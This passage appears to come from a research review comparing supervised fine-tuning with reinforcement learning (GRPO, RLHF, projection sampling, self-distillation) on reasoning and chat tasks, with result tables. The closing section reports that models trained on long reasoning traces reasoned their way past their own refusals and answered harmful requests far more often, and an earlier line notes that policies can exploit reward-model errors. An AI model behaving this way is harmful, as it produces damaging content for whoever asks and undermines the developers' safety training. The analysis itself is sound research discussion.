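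For SFT, they took answers from two sources, the stronger Qwen3-14B and their own GRPO model, which had started as the same Qwen2.5-7B. They first used one correct answer per problem, then matched the eight answers per problem that GRPO had seen, including the wrong ones, for a total of about 138,000.

| Training | Average on the 12 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| GRPO | 43.8 |
| SFT, one answer per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
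| SFT, one answer per problem, from the GRPO model | 38.7 |
| SFT, one answer per problem, 70% from the GRPO model | 40.1 |
| SFT, 138,000 answers, from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT, 138,000 answers, from the GRPO model | 43.7 |
| SFT, 138,000 answers, 90% from the GRPO model | 44.4 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning, but it would be safer to say that it can generalise as well. The lead of 0.6 points is about as large as its standard error, and they didn't repeat the training to measure how much scores vary between runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture led by 0.1 points.

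More importantly, the successful datasets came mostly or entirely from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so a developer can't collect them without running GRPO first. SFT on the stronger model's answers alone, which are what a developer would normally have, stayed seven points behind. The experiment shows that demonstrations can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, which is useful for training further models but doesn't make the third stage unnecessary.

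Answer format may also explain some of the gap. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. Guessing would score about 10, so the model was probably not giving its answer in a form the grader could read. Without MMLU-Pro and the closely related MMLU-Pro+, GRPO averages 44.7 and the SFT model averages 41.7, which shrinks the gap from about nine points to three.

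With the same amount of computation, training once on all the answers gave better results than repeating a smaller set for more epochs. Ren and colleagues found that repetition worked better than variety, but they used much longer reasoning traces and a stronger model. Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. They had a model sort the solutions into 138 methods, then trained on data without the rare ones. That model used rare methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for the model trained on the full mix. This shows that the model learns rare methods from its data, but not how much its overall score depends on them.

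GRPO may also benefit from ignoring some of its data. It gets no signal from problems that the policy always or never solves, so it learns mainly from those of medium difficulty. According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of reinforcement learning's advantage in vision-language models to this implicit filtering. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that dropping the problems GRPO never solved improved SFT's general reasoning, even though it left fewer examples.

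### Do the model's own samples matter more than the reward?

If the main benefit of reinforcement learning is that the model trains on its own kind of text, then rewriting demonstrations in the model's own style should give SFT much of the same benefit. Karan and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call projection sampling:

1. Show the model a question, the expert's solution and the beginning of an answer, and ask it to continue in its own words.
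2. Cut the answer at a random point and generate a new ending in the same way.
3. Accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours text the model would be likely to write without seeing the expert's solution.
4. Repeat this ten times, extend the answer by another block and start again from step 2.

They then ran ordinary SFT on the results. Among other methods, they compared it with self-distillation, which is also designed to learn from the model's own samples. One copy of the model, the student, answers the question normally. Another copy, the teacher, has also seen the expert's solution, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Neither method needs a reward model.

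Each cell shows the score on the new task, then the average score on older abilities. The chemistry and medicine experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the mathematics experiment used Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training | Chemistry | Hard mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 / 59.7 | 31.5 / 42.2 | 35.3 / 59.7 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 / 52.0 | 24.3 / 38.9 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
| SFT on a single rewrite | 61.3 / 55.8 | – | 45.7 / 51.2 |
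| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 26.7 / 40.4 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
| GRPO | – | 45.7 / 41.4 | – |
| SFT after projection sampling | 66.0 / 58.6 | 49.5 / 42.0 | 45.8 / 51.6 |

The results on forgetting support the explanation quite well. In chemistry and medicine, every method that made the training text more like the model's own preserved more of the older abilities on average than plain SFT. The rewriting also has to suit the particular model. Qwen did worse when it learned from solutions rewritten for Olmo, another open model, than it did with any of the other methods.

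Projection sampling had the higher average but did worse than plain SFT on some tests. After the medical training, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.7 to 52.3 with projection sampling and to 61.4 with plain SFT. Plain SFT's average was lower mainly because its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 91.8 to 36.4.

The evidence on learning the new task is mixed. In mathematics, projection sampling beat GRPO without any reward, which suggests that the reward isn't essential when good solutions are available. But self-distillation, which also trains on the model's own samples, scored 19 points below GRPO and even below the untrained model, so training on such samples is evidently not enough by itself. The comparison with GRPO may also favour projection sampling, because Karan and colleagues tuned the settings for SFT but used another paper's default settings for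 GRPO. Running GRPO after projection sampling raised the mathematics score further, to 54.5, so the reward still helped.

Projection sampling is a form of SFT, but it saves less computation than that suggests. By Karan and colleagues' formula, rewriting one demonstration of the maximum length (1,856 tokens) requires generating well over 100,000 tokens, the equivalent of at least 80 full answers. The developer rewrites the demonstrations once, before training, but has to do so again for each new base model.

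The best evidence that fresh samples matter for chat is the large gain Lanchantin and colleagues saw when they switched from offline to online DPO. However, a reward model still chose between the samples.

### When judging is easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues (2025) try to explain why RLHF can outperform training the policy directly on preference comparisons. This is surprising because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. They argue that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple reward model takes less data to learn, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that score well under some simple reward model, whereas direct training has to search among all policies.

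Reinforcement learning may help because judging an answer is easier than producing one. InstructGPT is consistent with this, since a small reward model was enough to improve a much larger policy. Mathematics with known answers is an extreme case, because a few lines of code can check a solution that is very hard to find. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning should help least where judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, as with a difficult diagnosis.

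This explanation would also apply to a reward inferred from demonstrations, as long as the reward is simpler than the policy. The exact log-ratio reward used in *Self-Rewarding PPO* isn't simpler than the policy, since computing it takes two full copies of the language model. PPO still improved on SFT in that paper, so this can't be the only explanation.

Hou and colleagues' data is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies mainly on judgment. About 71% of their 138,000 answers were wrong, and SFT did better with the wrong answers than without them. Wrong solutions can still contain many correct steps. But the model that wrote the best of this data had already been trained with a reward, so the result doesn't show that judgment is unnecessary.

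### From checkable answers to helpfulness and harmlessness

Nearly all the recent evidence in this dispute comes from tasks with checkable answers. Chu and colleagues used only such tasks, and both Ren and colleagues and Hou and colleagues trained models only on them. Only two older studies, the InstructGPT paper and the one by Kirk and colleagues, directly compare SFT with RLHF as developers use it for chat.

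Two differences make it risky to apply these results to RLHF. First, a program that checks arithmetic is right nearly every time, whereas a learned reward model has errors that the policy can exploit, so generalisation measured with such a program is probably an upper limit for RLHF. Second, a mathematics problem has one right answer and many routes to it, so extra samples can teach new routes. A request for advice has many acceptable answers of different quality, so extra samples help only if there is a way to rank them.

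The available open-ended results show smaller differences. In Karan and colleagues' medical task, where a model graded the answers to 1,000 questions, the four trained models scored between 44.8 and 46.6, a difference that could be due to chance. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, SFT clearly beat GRPO on reasoning, but the results on instructions, open-ended quality and truthfulness were mixed. Training on solutions without the long reasoning also led to higher reward model scores for open-ended answers (2.11 against 1.42), so the best data for reasoning was not the best for chat.

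Training that improved reasoning also made models less harmless. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests. The 14-billion-parameter base model gave fully harmful answers to 20.0% of them, compared with 23.3% after SFT on solutions without long reasoning and 53.7% after SFT on the same solutions with it, even though the training data contained only mathematics. In 67.3% of its answers, the model trained on long reasoning reasoned its way towards complying, for example by deciding that the request was for educational purposes, compared with 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. Their comparison with GRPO doesn't cover safety, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on the same problems would have done less damage.
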